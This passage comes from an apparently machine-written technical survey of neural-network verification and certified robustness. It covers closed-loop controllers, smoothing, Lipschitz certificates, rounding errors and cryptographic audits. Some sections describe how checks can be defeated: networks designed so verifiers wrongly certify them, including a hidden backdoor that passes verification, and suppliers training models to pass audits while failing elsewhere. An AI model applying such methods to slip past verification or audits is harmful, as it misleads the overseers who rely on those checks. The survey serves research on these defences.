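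This guarantee allows up to one run in twenty to stray outside the calculated limits. It also assumes that the equations of motion are right and that new runs resemble the recorded ones. A new metal door in the hallway could make the second assumption false. So could a change to the steering rule, because the car would then visit different places.

Other researchers have made the problem smaller by dividing the route. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats each section of track, such as a left turn, as a separate scenario. Its version of the racing car moves one square at a time on a grid and has only eight possible headings. A proof about this car applies to a real one only if the grid captures the real car's motion well enough.

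### Controllers that use cameras

Cameras are harder still, because no simple formula gives the image a camera will produce from a given position. One solution is to verify the system in an artificial world where the image can be calculated. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues) does this with computer-generated 3D scenes. The method calculates an "interval image", which represents all the images the camera could produce from a region of positions. The proof assumes that the scene is an accurate copy of the real place.

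A perception contract relates the true state to the network's estimate of it, leaving out the images. For example, it might state that a car's estimated distance from the centre of its lane is within a certain error of the true distance (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*). Engineers can then use ordinary methods to prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the contract holds. They cannot prove the contract itself, because it depends on the true position behind each image, so they check it against data. Researchers have used such contracts to find the ranges of light and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe. Mitra and colleagues also describe methods that turn a network's measured error rates into the probability of an accident. These methods work only if the test images represent the conditions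 of use.

Most of the recent work replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates an image for each state. Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input, to make the images more varied. A verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers, which can produce a far wider range of images than the camera would. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the random input, so that the network generates exactly one image for each state. This narrowed the calculated safety margins by a factor of between 1.9 and 69 on four simulated tasks. The method assumes that nothing besides the state affects the image, including the weather and the time of day.

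Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore some of this variation. Their image generator takes a few physical quantities, such as lighting, as inputs, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. They tested it on a simulated car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 47 per cent of them safe, found failures in 35 per cent and left 18 per cent unresolved after 550 hours on a graphics processor. No controller could have prevented many of these failures, because full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second every second, which is too little to stop it in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

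Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the generator on simulated images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also replaced the original network for estimating distance, which was too slow to verify, with a simpler one that had an average error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

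## Image classifiers with certified robustness

To verify a car that steers by camera, researchers have to model every picture the camera might take. Certified robustness avoids this problem by starting from an existing picture and covering only the pictures close to it. Researchers can therefore issue certificates for full-size photographs in a thousand categories, far beyond what closed-loop proofs can handle. The proofs behind these certificates are sound, but they protect a classifier only from attackers who make the small changes they cover.

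### Why defences kept failing

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is a whole number from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), and researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1.

An attacker makes an adversarial example by adjusting an image to increase the network's error while keeping the network's weights fixed. The attacker calculates how the error depends on each pixel value, using the same method that training uses to find how the error on fixed images depends on each weight, so that it can adjust the weights to reduce that error.

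Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because they add up. Suppose a score is the sum of all 150,528 values in the image, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every value by one brightness step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.015. A network can therefore be accurate on images with random noise and still fail on deliberate changes too faint to see.

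The standard defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is to minimize the worst error that any small change could cause. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so training approximates it with a known attack, and a better attack may still succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that the most anyone can say about such a network is that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. A certificate covers every attack whose changes stay within the stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

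Researchers usually measure the size of a change to a picture as either the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The pictures within a given distance (the radius) of the original form a "ball" around it. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at that radius.

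### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation applies the range tracking described earlier to an image and all small changes to it. Suppose a classifier receives two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs become ranges. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.
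3. Another unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The sum inside lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the unit's value lies between 0 and 0.1.
4. The classifier answers "cat" if the first unit minus half the second is positive. The lowest possible result is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the answer is "cat" for every allowed change, and the program issues a certificate.

If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.13, the same steps give a lower bound of −0.04, so they cannot certify the answer. The answer is still safe because the true lowest result is 0.04, but tracking ranges alone cannot prove it, as with the toy network earlier.

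In a deep network the ranges grow looser with each layer, so designers train the network to keep them narrow, which makes it less accurate. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) lists results for CROWN-IBP, then the leading method of this kind, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. When the attacker could change each value by 8 of the 255 steps, certified accuracy averaged about 28 per cent. The method needs only one pass through the network for each certificate, but Cullen and colleagues note that the time and memory it needs limit the size of the networks it can handle.

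### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in every copy.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer. This procedure as a whole is the "smoothed classifier".
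4. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit pA for the probability of the winning answer and an upper limit pB for the probability of any other answer.
5. Certify the answer within the Euclidean radius

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because 90 per cent of the curve lies below that point, and likewise Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

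The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier that would lose the most votes from this move has a flat boundary between answers, at right angles to the attacker's direction. For that classifier, the winning answer's share falls from Φ(1.28) = 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 reduces the share to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 0.5, where another answer can win. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the move, so the proof needs no assumption about how the network works inside.

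The program can only estimate the probabilities, so a certificate may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and kept that risk to 0.1 per cent. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the certified radius is only about four times the standard deviation of the noise. More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides the details that distinguish one category from another.

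### Lipschitz networks

A third approach builds the limit into the network. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, moving the picture by a distance d moves its list of scores by at most L × d. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate for Euclidean distance:

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

If L = 1 and the two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is (0.9 − 0.4)/√2 ≈ 0.35. Dividing by √2 accounts for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises.

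The exact Lipschitz constants of standard convolutional networks are unknown, and multiplying the limits for each layer usually gives a number far too large to be useful. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict the layers, often to operations that preserve distances, such as rotations. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. The standard network's top score led by 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed up to a distance of 0.24. This guarantee takes one pass through the network to compute and doesn't depend on chance, but it holds only if the program's arithmetic is sound.

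### How little a radius of 0.64 covers

If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 in L2 distance evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture with values scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.00165, or 0.42 of one brightness step on the 0-to-255 scale. Within the same distance, the attacker could instead change a single value by 163 steps or a hundred values by 16 steps each.

Ordinary alterations to a picture are much larger than the certified radius. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a column of 224 pixels from black to white or from white to black. The Euclidean distance is √(224 × 3), or about 26, which is 40 times the certified radius, though few people would notice the change. Rotating a picture slightly has a similar effect along every sharp edge. A white patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a black background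 produces a distance of about 35, so a sticker on a road sign is also far outside the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that a radius certified under one measure of distance can shrink greatly when the attacker uses another. If the attacker may change every value a little, a Euclidean radius has to be divided by the square root of the number of values, which reduces 0.64 to less than half a step per value.

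### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Ghiasi and colleagues built the "Shadow Attack", which makes large changes to an image and obtains a certificate for the wrong answer. Most attacks stop just after the answer changes, when the classifier's answers for noisy copies of the image still disagree, so the certificate is small or missing. The Shadow Attack keeps changing the image until it is far enough inside the wrong class that those answers agree.

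The attack keeps the picture looking natural by penalizing changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, shift the overall colour or affect red, green and blue differently. The remaining changes look like soft shadows and highlights. To attack smoothed classifiers, Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies of each picture and adjusted it over 300 steps so that the wrong answer would win the vote by a wide margin. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and gave it a large certificate.

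| Pictures and noise level | Mean certified radius, unmodified | Mean certified radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had larger certificates than the genuine ones. On ImageNet, their certificates were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. But to save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the wrong categories for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger certificates.

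The CROWN-IBP networks did no better. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, they gave a wrong answer with a certificate for about 33 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and a correct answer with a certificate for only about 28 per cent of the unmodified pictures.

The theorems still hold. The swan's certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the attacked picture will not alter the answer "hook". The attacker had moved the picture outside the ball around the original, and the program then computed a new ball around the altered picture.

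### Changes that a classifier should notice

A certificate can also cover a ball so large that it includes pictures that really belong to another category, which a certified classifier will then misclassify. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They used a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

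Researchers altered images of digits in two ways, keeping each change within a set limit. A program took 100 test digits, found a similar-looking example of a different digit for each, and made the image as much like that example as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label for 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

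The certified network kept its original answer for 96 per cent of the program's pictures, much as certified. But its answers matched the labels people gave for only 63 per cent of those pictures and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof of 87 per cent accuracy assumed that a change of up to 0.4 never turns one digit into another.

Training for robustness seemed to make this problem worse. When changes of up to 0.3 led people to relabel a digit, an ordinary network gave the new label in 33 per cent of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. These percentages come from only about twenty pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks against steadily larger changes.

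A limit of 0.4 is very large, equal to 102 brightness steps in every pixel, and the researchers chose MNIST because no other dataset had such robust networks. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19. Certified radii now rarely exceed 3, so this failure is not yet a practical problem for photographs, but it would become one if the radii grew much larger. Designers cannot easily find a better measure of distance either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories would solve the classification problem, because a program could give each new picture the label of its nearest known example.

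### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make image classifiers secure in deployment. A certificate gives a minimum distance from a picture to the nearest one that the classifier would label differently. That neighbour may be an attack on a genuine picture, or the original of a picture that has already been attacked. An operator who doesn't know the picture's true category can't tell which from the distance. Researchers avoid this difficulty when they calculate certified accuracy because they know the true category of every test picture.

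Cullen and colleagues argue in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip all smaller changes to the image. In their experiments, an attack that used this information found the smallest adversarial change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks did, and it reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent. They therefore want to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Their broadest worry is that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards, which would make certification a form of "security theater".

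The first argument is correct, but a useful guarantee remains. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 64 per cent at radius 1, and an attacker can move each picture by a distance of at most 1. The classifier will still label every attacked version of those 64 per cent of pictures correctly, and the operator doesn't need to know which pictures the attacker has changed. Cullen and colleagues accept that answers stay constant against an attacker with such a limit, so the dispute is mostly about whether real attackers are limited in this way. The Shadow Attack shows that they can move a picture much further without making it look unnatural.

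A small certified radius is only weak evidence of an attack. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, attacked pictures had smaller radii on average. But at σ = 0.5 the spread was about 0.2 in both groups, nearly as large as the gap between their averages, so any cut-off that caught most attacks would also reject many genuine pictures. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable sign of an attack.

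Their other two arguments have less evidence. Attackers already succeeded without using certificates, so a 10 per cent smaller change is a modest gain. The claim about complacency is plausible, but they call for research on how users interpret certificates and offer none themselves.

Defenders of certification reply that some protection is better than none, and that the methods are still meant for specialists who understand their limits. Brau and colleagues, who favour Lipschitz networks, acknowledge that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Proving it correct would require knowing the true answer at the moment of use, and they say no current approach is close to achieving this. The defenders' argument is convincing when engineers can show that disturbances stay small, as with faint sensor noise. It is much weaker for a car that has to read road signs, because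 anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen substantially since the first results. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49 to 56 per cent.

Much of the later progress came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. The program adds noise as before, but a diffusion model cleans each copy before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier can be one trained on ordinary photographs. But the cleaned images do not exactly match the originals, and the errors grow with the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that led to the most damaging errors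 and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent Lipschitz results. Its training method keeps the layers distance-preserving with less computation, so the networks could be built with up to 2 billion parameters. Earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with accuracy on unmodified pictures in brackets.

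| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41 (57) |
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 74 (79) | – |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 64 (79) | 22 (41) |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 29 (68) | – |

The 2025 figures are based on 100 images, so the true value of the 74 per cent figure could be from about 64 to 82 per cent. The improvement over the best earlier method at that radius is six images. The gain since 2019, however, is too large to be explained by sampling error.

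Robust classifiers are still less accurate on unmodified pictures. A larger classifier of a similar design gets 88.6 per cent of ImageNet right without any defence, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), about 10 points more than the smoothed classifier at its best. The Lipschitz network trained for radius 1 gets only 41 per cent of unmodified pictures right. The loss is much smaller on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where Hu and colleagues reached 92.7 per cent on unmodified pictures and a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent at radius 0.14, using extra training pictures from a diffusion model. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so more data will not close the gap quickly.

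The two methods also need heavy computation at different stages. To certify each picture, Hedayatnia and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of it through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then through the classifier. This would be far too slow for live video, although the copies can run in parallel on many processors. The largest Lipschitz network needed 16 high-end graphics processors for training, but it certifies a picture in one pass. Hu and colleagues also consider smoothing's error rate of up to 0.1 per cent unacceptable for security. That seems minor beside the 26 per cent of pictures that even the best smoothed classifier gets wrong or cannot certify at radius 0.5.

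### Other kinds of change, and use in products

Gaussian noise on every pixel certifies only a round ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes the search for kinds of noise that certify other shapes. For example, suppose a designer adds one random number to the brightness of the whole picture instead of a separate number to each value. With σ = 0.5 and the same vote of 90 to 10 per cent, the formula again gives 0.64, but this now covers a uniform change of up to 163 steps in every value (ignoring values that reach pure black or white). The certificate covers no other kind of change, so an attacker could rotate the picture or add a sticker instead.

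Hu and colleagues cite work extending certificates to medical images, malware detection and the combined sensors of self-driving cars. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that count edits instead of measuring distance. Lipschitz methods are hard to apply to the attention layers in most current language models and many image models, because those layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant. Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

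None of these papers reports a certified classifier in a commercial product. In 2025 Cullen and colleagues judged that research projects on certification had "remained at low levels of technology readiness". They blame the threat model, but also point out that papers rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and that the standard image datasets may not resemble a company's own data. A company also can't interpret a radius of 2 without knowing how far apart its own images usually are. They suggest that developers build shared, openly audited software for certification, as they have for differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data.

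## Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Certificates rely on theorems about exact real numbers, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can undermine a proof both in the deployed network and in the program that checks it. The errors are tiny in ordinary networks, but someone can design a network that magnifies them and obtain a proof that it is robust when it is not.

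### One sum with two answers

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, stores each number to 24 binary digits. The number 2²⁴ is 16,777,216. Adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, so the computer has to round it. The numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 are equally close, and the standard rule for ties picks the first. The 1 has disappeared, so in single precision

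2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

Double precision stores 53 binary digits, enough to hold 16,777,217 exactly, so the same sum gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 last.

Each unit in a network may add hundreds or thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the software and the processor. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards and found that their rounding errors usually differed.

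### Pictures that a verifier had ruled out

Jia and Rinard trained one small classifier on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10 pictures. They checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and then looked for counterexamples to its proofs:

1. They darkened a test picture until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have made the proof fail.
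2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They added minute random changes to the result, staying within the allowed limit, until rounding errors tipped the network into the wrong answer.

They tried 32 pictures from each collection on each of the five implementations, 320 cases in all, and found a misclassified picture in 82. A fast method with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, half of the cases that used it. Some of the other searches failed only because the verifier ran out of time.

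CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates the effect of each change, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, which were chosen to be as fragile as possible. These overestimates left some room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of getting the same protection from a complete verifier by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Nobody has proved that such a margin is large enough, and a hostile designer can make the errors larger. They also built a network that made CROWN give a wrong result.

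### Networks designed to mislead

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes networks designed with a component whose effect disappears in the verifier's arithmetic, like the 1 in the sum above, but not in the deployed network. The verifier, MIPVerify, passes its calculations to a separate optimization program, which determines the order of operations. Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify with three such programs on 8,500 versions of their network. Every time, it wrongly reported that no input could change the network's answer.

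The first design had suspiciously large weights, so Zombori and colleagues spread these over 20 or 50 layers. MIPVerify still gave wrong results for the disguised networks in more than 92 per cent of trials at the weakest setting and in all trials at stronger ones. The researchers also attached the component to a normal digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular mark in the picture. The altered classifier passed verification exactly as the original did. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

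In these examples the verifier made the rounding error, but more careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve the problem. Some verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which guarantees that the range contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that the network's computed output can still fall outside this range. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier working in double precision correctly gets a range from 1 to 1, but a network running in single precision gets 0.

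Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A verifier could in principle account for every order in which the deployed network might add its terms, but they argue that this is much harder computationally.

### A certifier with its own proof

Ordinary programming errors can also invalidate a certificate, even when the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that issues Lipschitz certificates. They took a digit classifier with no special training for robustness and rescaled its weights, which left its real robustness essentially unchanged. The program then reported that the classifier was both correct and certified on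 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 MNIST test images, at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

The cause was a precaution against dividing by zero. The program added one billionth to a length before dividing by it, which made the result badly wrong when the length was far below a billionth. The program therefore underestimated how quickly the network's scores could change. A second bug gave a certificate of any size to a picture whose scores were all tied, even though the slightest change to such a picture can alter the answer. Only the third flaw came from rounding. For extremely small weights, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified everything. The method also approaches the true constant from below and can stop too early, which leaves the estimate too low.

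Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. Their program calculates with exact fractions and approaches the constant from above. After a one-time preparation that took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, it needed about 8 milliseconds per answer. It certified 95.74 per cent of the MNIST images at radius 0.3, nearly as many as the 95.76 per cent certified by the unverified program. However, its specification still describes a network that calculates with real numbers, and Tobler and colleagues left that gap to future research.

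### Accidental and planted errors

Murray tested whether the gap matters in practice, since Lipschitz certificates might be conservative enough to allow for the network's rounding errors. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates from the Dafny program only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, much smaller than a single brightness step in one pixel (about 0.004). At the radii that researchers normally use, Murray found none for unmodified test images.

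Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, down from 98.40, and the program still certified 9,549 of its 10,000 answers. The table gives the number of certified test images for which Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

| Images | Radius | Ordinary network | Altered network |
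|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certificates) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

For developers who train and certify their own classifier, accidental rounding in the network is therefore a small threat, much smaller than stickers and soft shadows. Accidental errors inside a verifier deserve more attention, since Jia and Rinard cite wrong results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks with no attacker involved.

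Planted errors matter when the supplier of a network benefits from a false proof. A company might download a network that someone else advertises as robust, or a regulator might use a verifier to approve a manufacturer's product. In either case the supplier chooses the weights, so a proof that ignores rounding gives little protection. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks in the laboratory, but there seems to be no published case of such a network in commercial use.

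### What sound arithmetic costs

Murray's solution adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate, which normally requires the top score's lead over each rival, m, to exceed Lε, the most that a change of size ε can reduce that lead in exact arithmetic. The new test is

m > Lε + E

where E limits the combined effect of rounding at the picture and at every other picture within the radius. If m = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the picture gets a certificate only if E is below 0.2. In the altered networks E is enormous, so none of their answers pass at the normal radii.

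On MNIST the allowance reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the share from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised this to 33 per cent. Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Preparing the CIFAR-10 network takes about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours, because the program replaces most of the exact fractions in that step with double-precision numbers and tracks the error. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The Dafny program's code is verified, but its theorem ignores rounding in the network.

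The number of certificates lost by allowing for rounding depends heavily on precision. Murray's program and an older verifier called ERAN lost none in double precision, but neither could certify any pictures in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers use formats this short to make networks run faster, so the fastest networks are the hardest to certify. Even in single precision, ERAN's standard version verified 90 per cent of the MNIST images but at most 0.02 per cent in each of four other image collections.

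Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. One verifier, ESBMC, in its basic configuration, solved 162 correctly and made no errors, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, solved 371 correctly but reported faults in 121 programs that had none. According to Murray, the largest network in this benchmark has only 170,000 parameters.

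*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) describes JET, a verifier that runs on a graphics processor and rounds the limits of its ranges outwards, so that they are guaranteed to contain the network's values in exact arithmetic. PyRAT, another verifier, does this on ordinary processors but loses the guarantee on graphics processors, because its software library there cannot control the direction of rounding. In preliminary tests, Tsao and Talbot found wrong results from several leading verifiers. JET accounts for rounding in its own calculations but not in the deployed network, which could round differently and produce values outside JET's ranges.

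Fixed-point networks avoid the problem by restricting every number to whole multiples of a fixed step. If all weights and inputs are whole numbers from −128 to 127, the product of any two is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 1,000 products never exceeds 16,384,000. That is below 2²⁴, so single precision stores every intermediate total exactly and the order of addition doesn't matter. The verifier and the deployed network can then compute the same function. The drawback is that the network is coarser, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

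### When the supplier has seen the test

Cryptographic model certification is meant for buyers who distrust a supplier but cannot inspect its network because the supplier wants to keep it secret. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that prevents it from swapping the model later. It then gives an auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which can show, for example, that the sealed model scored at least 95 per cent on the auditor's data, without revealing anything else about the model.

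In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) passed such audits with models that should have failed. The cryptography worked as designed, but the audit data were not independent of the model, as the audits assumed. If a supplier sees the data before sealing its model, it can train the model to do well on those examples and behave differently on everything else. Luck and colleagues produced models with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data and under 30 per cent on new data from the same source. An insurer could use this method to pass an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly rejects most claims.

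Requiring proof that the supplier trained the model correctly doesn't help, because the supplier can follow the training procedure on forged data. Standard statistical tests did not reliably distinguish the forged data from the auditor's. Luck and colleagues found that, of nine published schemes, three were vulnerable to the attack, three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, and three resisted it.

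They reverse the order, so that the supplier seals the model before the auditor draws fresh data. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent. With 10,000 fresh examples, the auditor can approve any model that makes errors on up to 7 per cent of them. A model with a true error rate above 9 per cent would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. With 40,000 examples, the two limits fall to 6 and 7 per cent. The auditor needs new data for each audit, since a supplier that has seen the old examples could train its next model on them. The guarantee also covers only data from the same source, so it may not apply if the insurer's customers change.

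This procedure doesn't fix certificates of differential privacy, which limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The supplier provides that data and can weaken a person's protection by including several copies of their record. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate cryptographic key, which would expose duplicates, but they have not yet built an efficient scheme or proved one secure against other kinds of forgery.

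## Safe trial and error with Gaussian processes

The networks in the previous sections had finished learning before anyone tried to prove them safe, but a machine that learns on real hardware also needs protection while it learns. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tunes a machine by trying only settings whose predicted performance, minus a safety margin, stays above a threshold. A theorem limits the risk of an unsafe trial, but the theorem's margin depends on a constant that engineers do not know how to find, so users have generally relied on a rule of thumb instead.

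### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's controller. Each trial tests one setting x and returns a noisy measurement of the drone's performance, f(x), where the function f is unknown in advance. Each trial also takes time and wears the drone. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next setting. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for the performance at every setting.

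The predictions depend on a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the results at two settings should be related. A common bell-shaped kernel has the value 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by a "length scale". Suppose the model starts with μ = 0 and σ = 1 everywhere, and the first trial measures a performance of exactly 1. For any other setting, the model then predicts μ = ρ and σ = √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the kernel's value for that setting and the tried one. This gives μ = 0.97 and σ = 0.25 a quarter of a length scale away, and μ = 0.61 and σ = 0.80 a full length scale away.

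SafeOpt calculates a cautious lower limit on performance:

lower limit = μ − βσ

With β = 2, the lower limit is 0.48 at the nearer setting and −0.98 at the farther one. If the threshold is 0.2, only the nearer setting is acceptable.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. The engineer supplies the threshold, the kernel, a Lipschitz constant for f and at least one setting already known to be safe.
2. The program calculates the lower limit μ − βσ and the upper limit μ + βσ for every setting.
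3. It extends the safe set from settings already in it. If one of these has a lower limit of 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and the Lipschitz constant is 5, every setting within a distance of 0.6/5 = 0.12 is safe too.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set.
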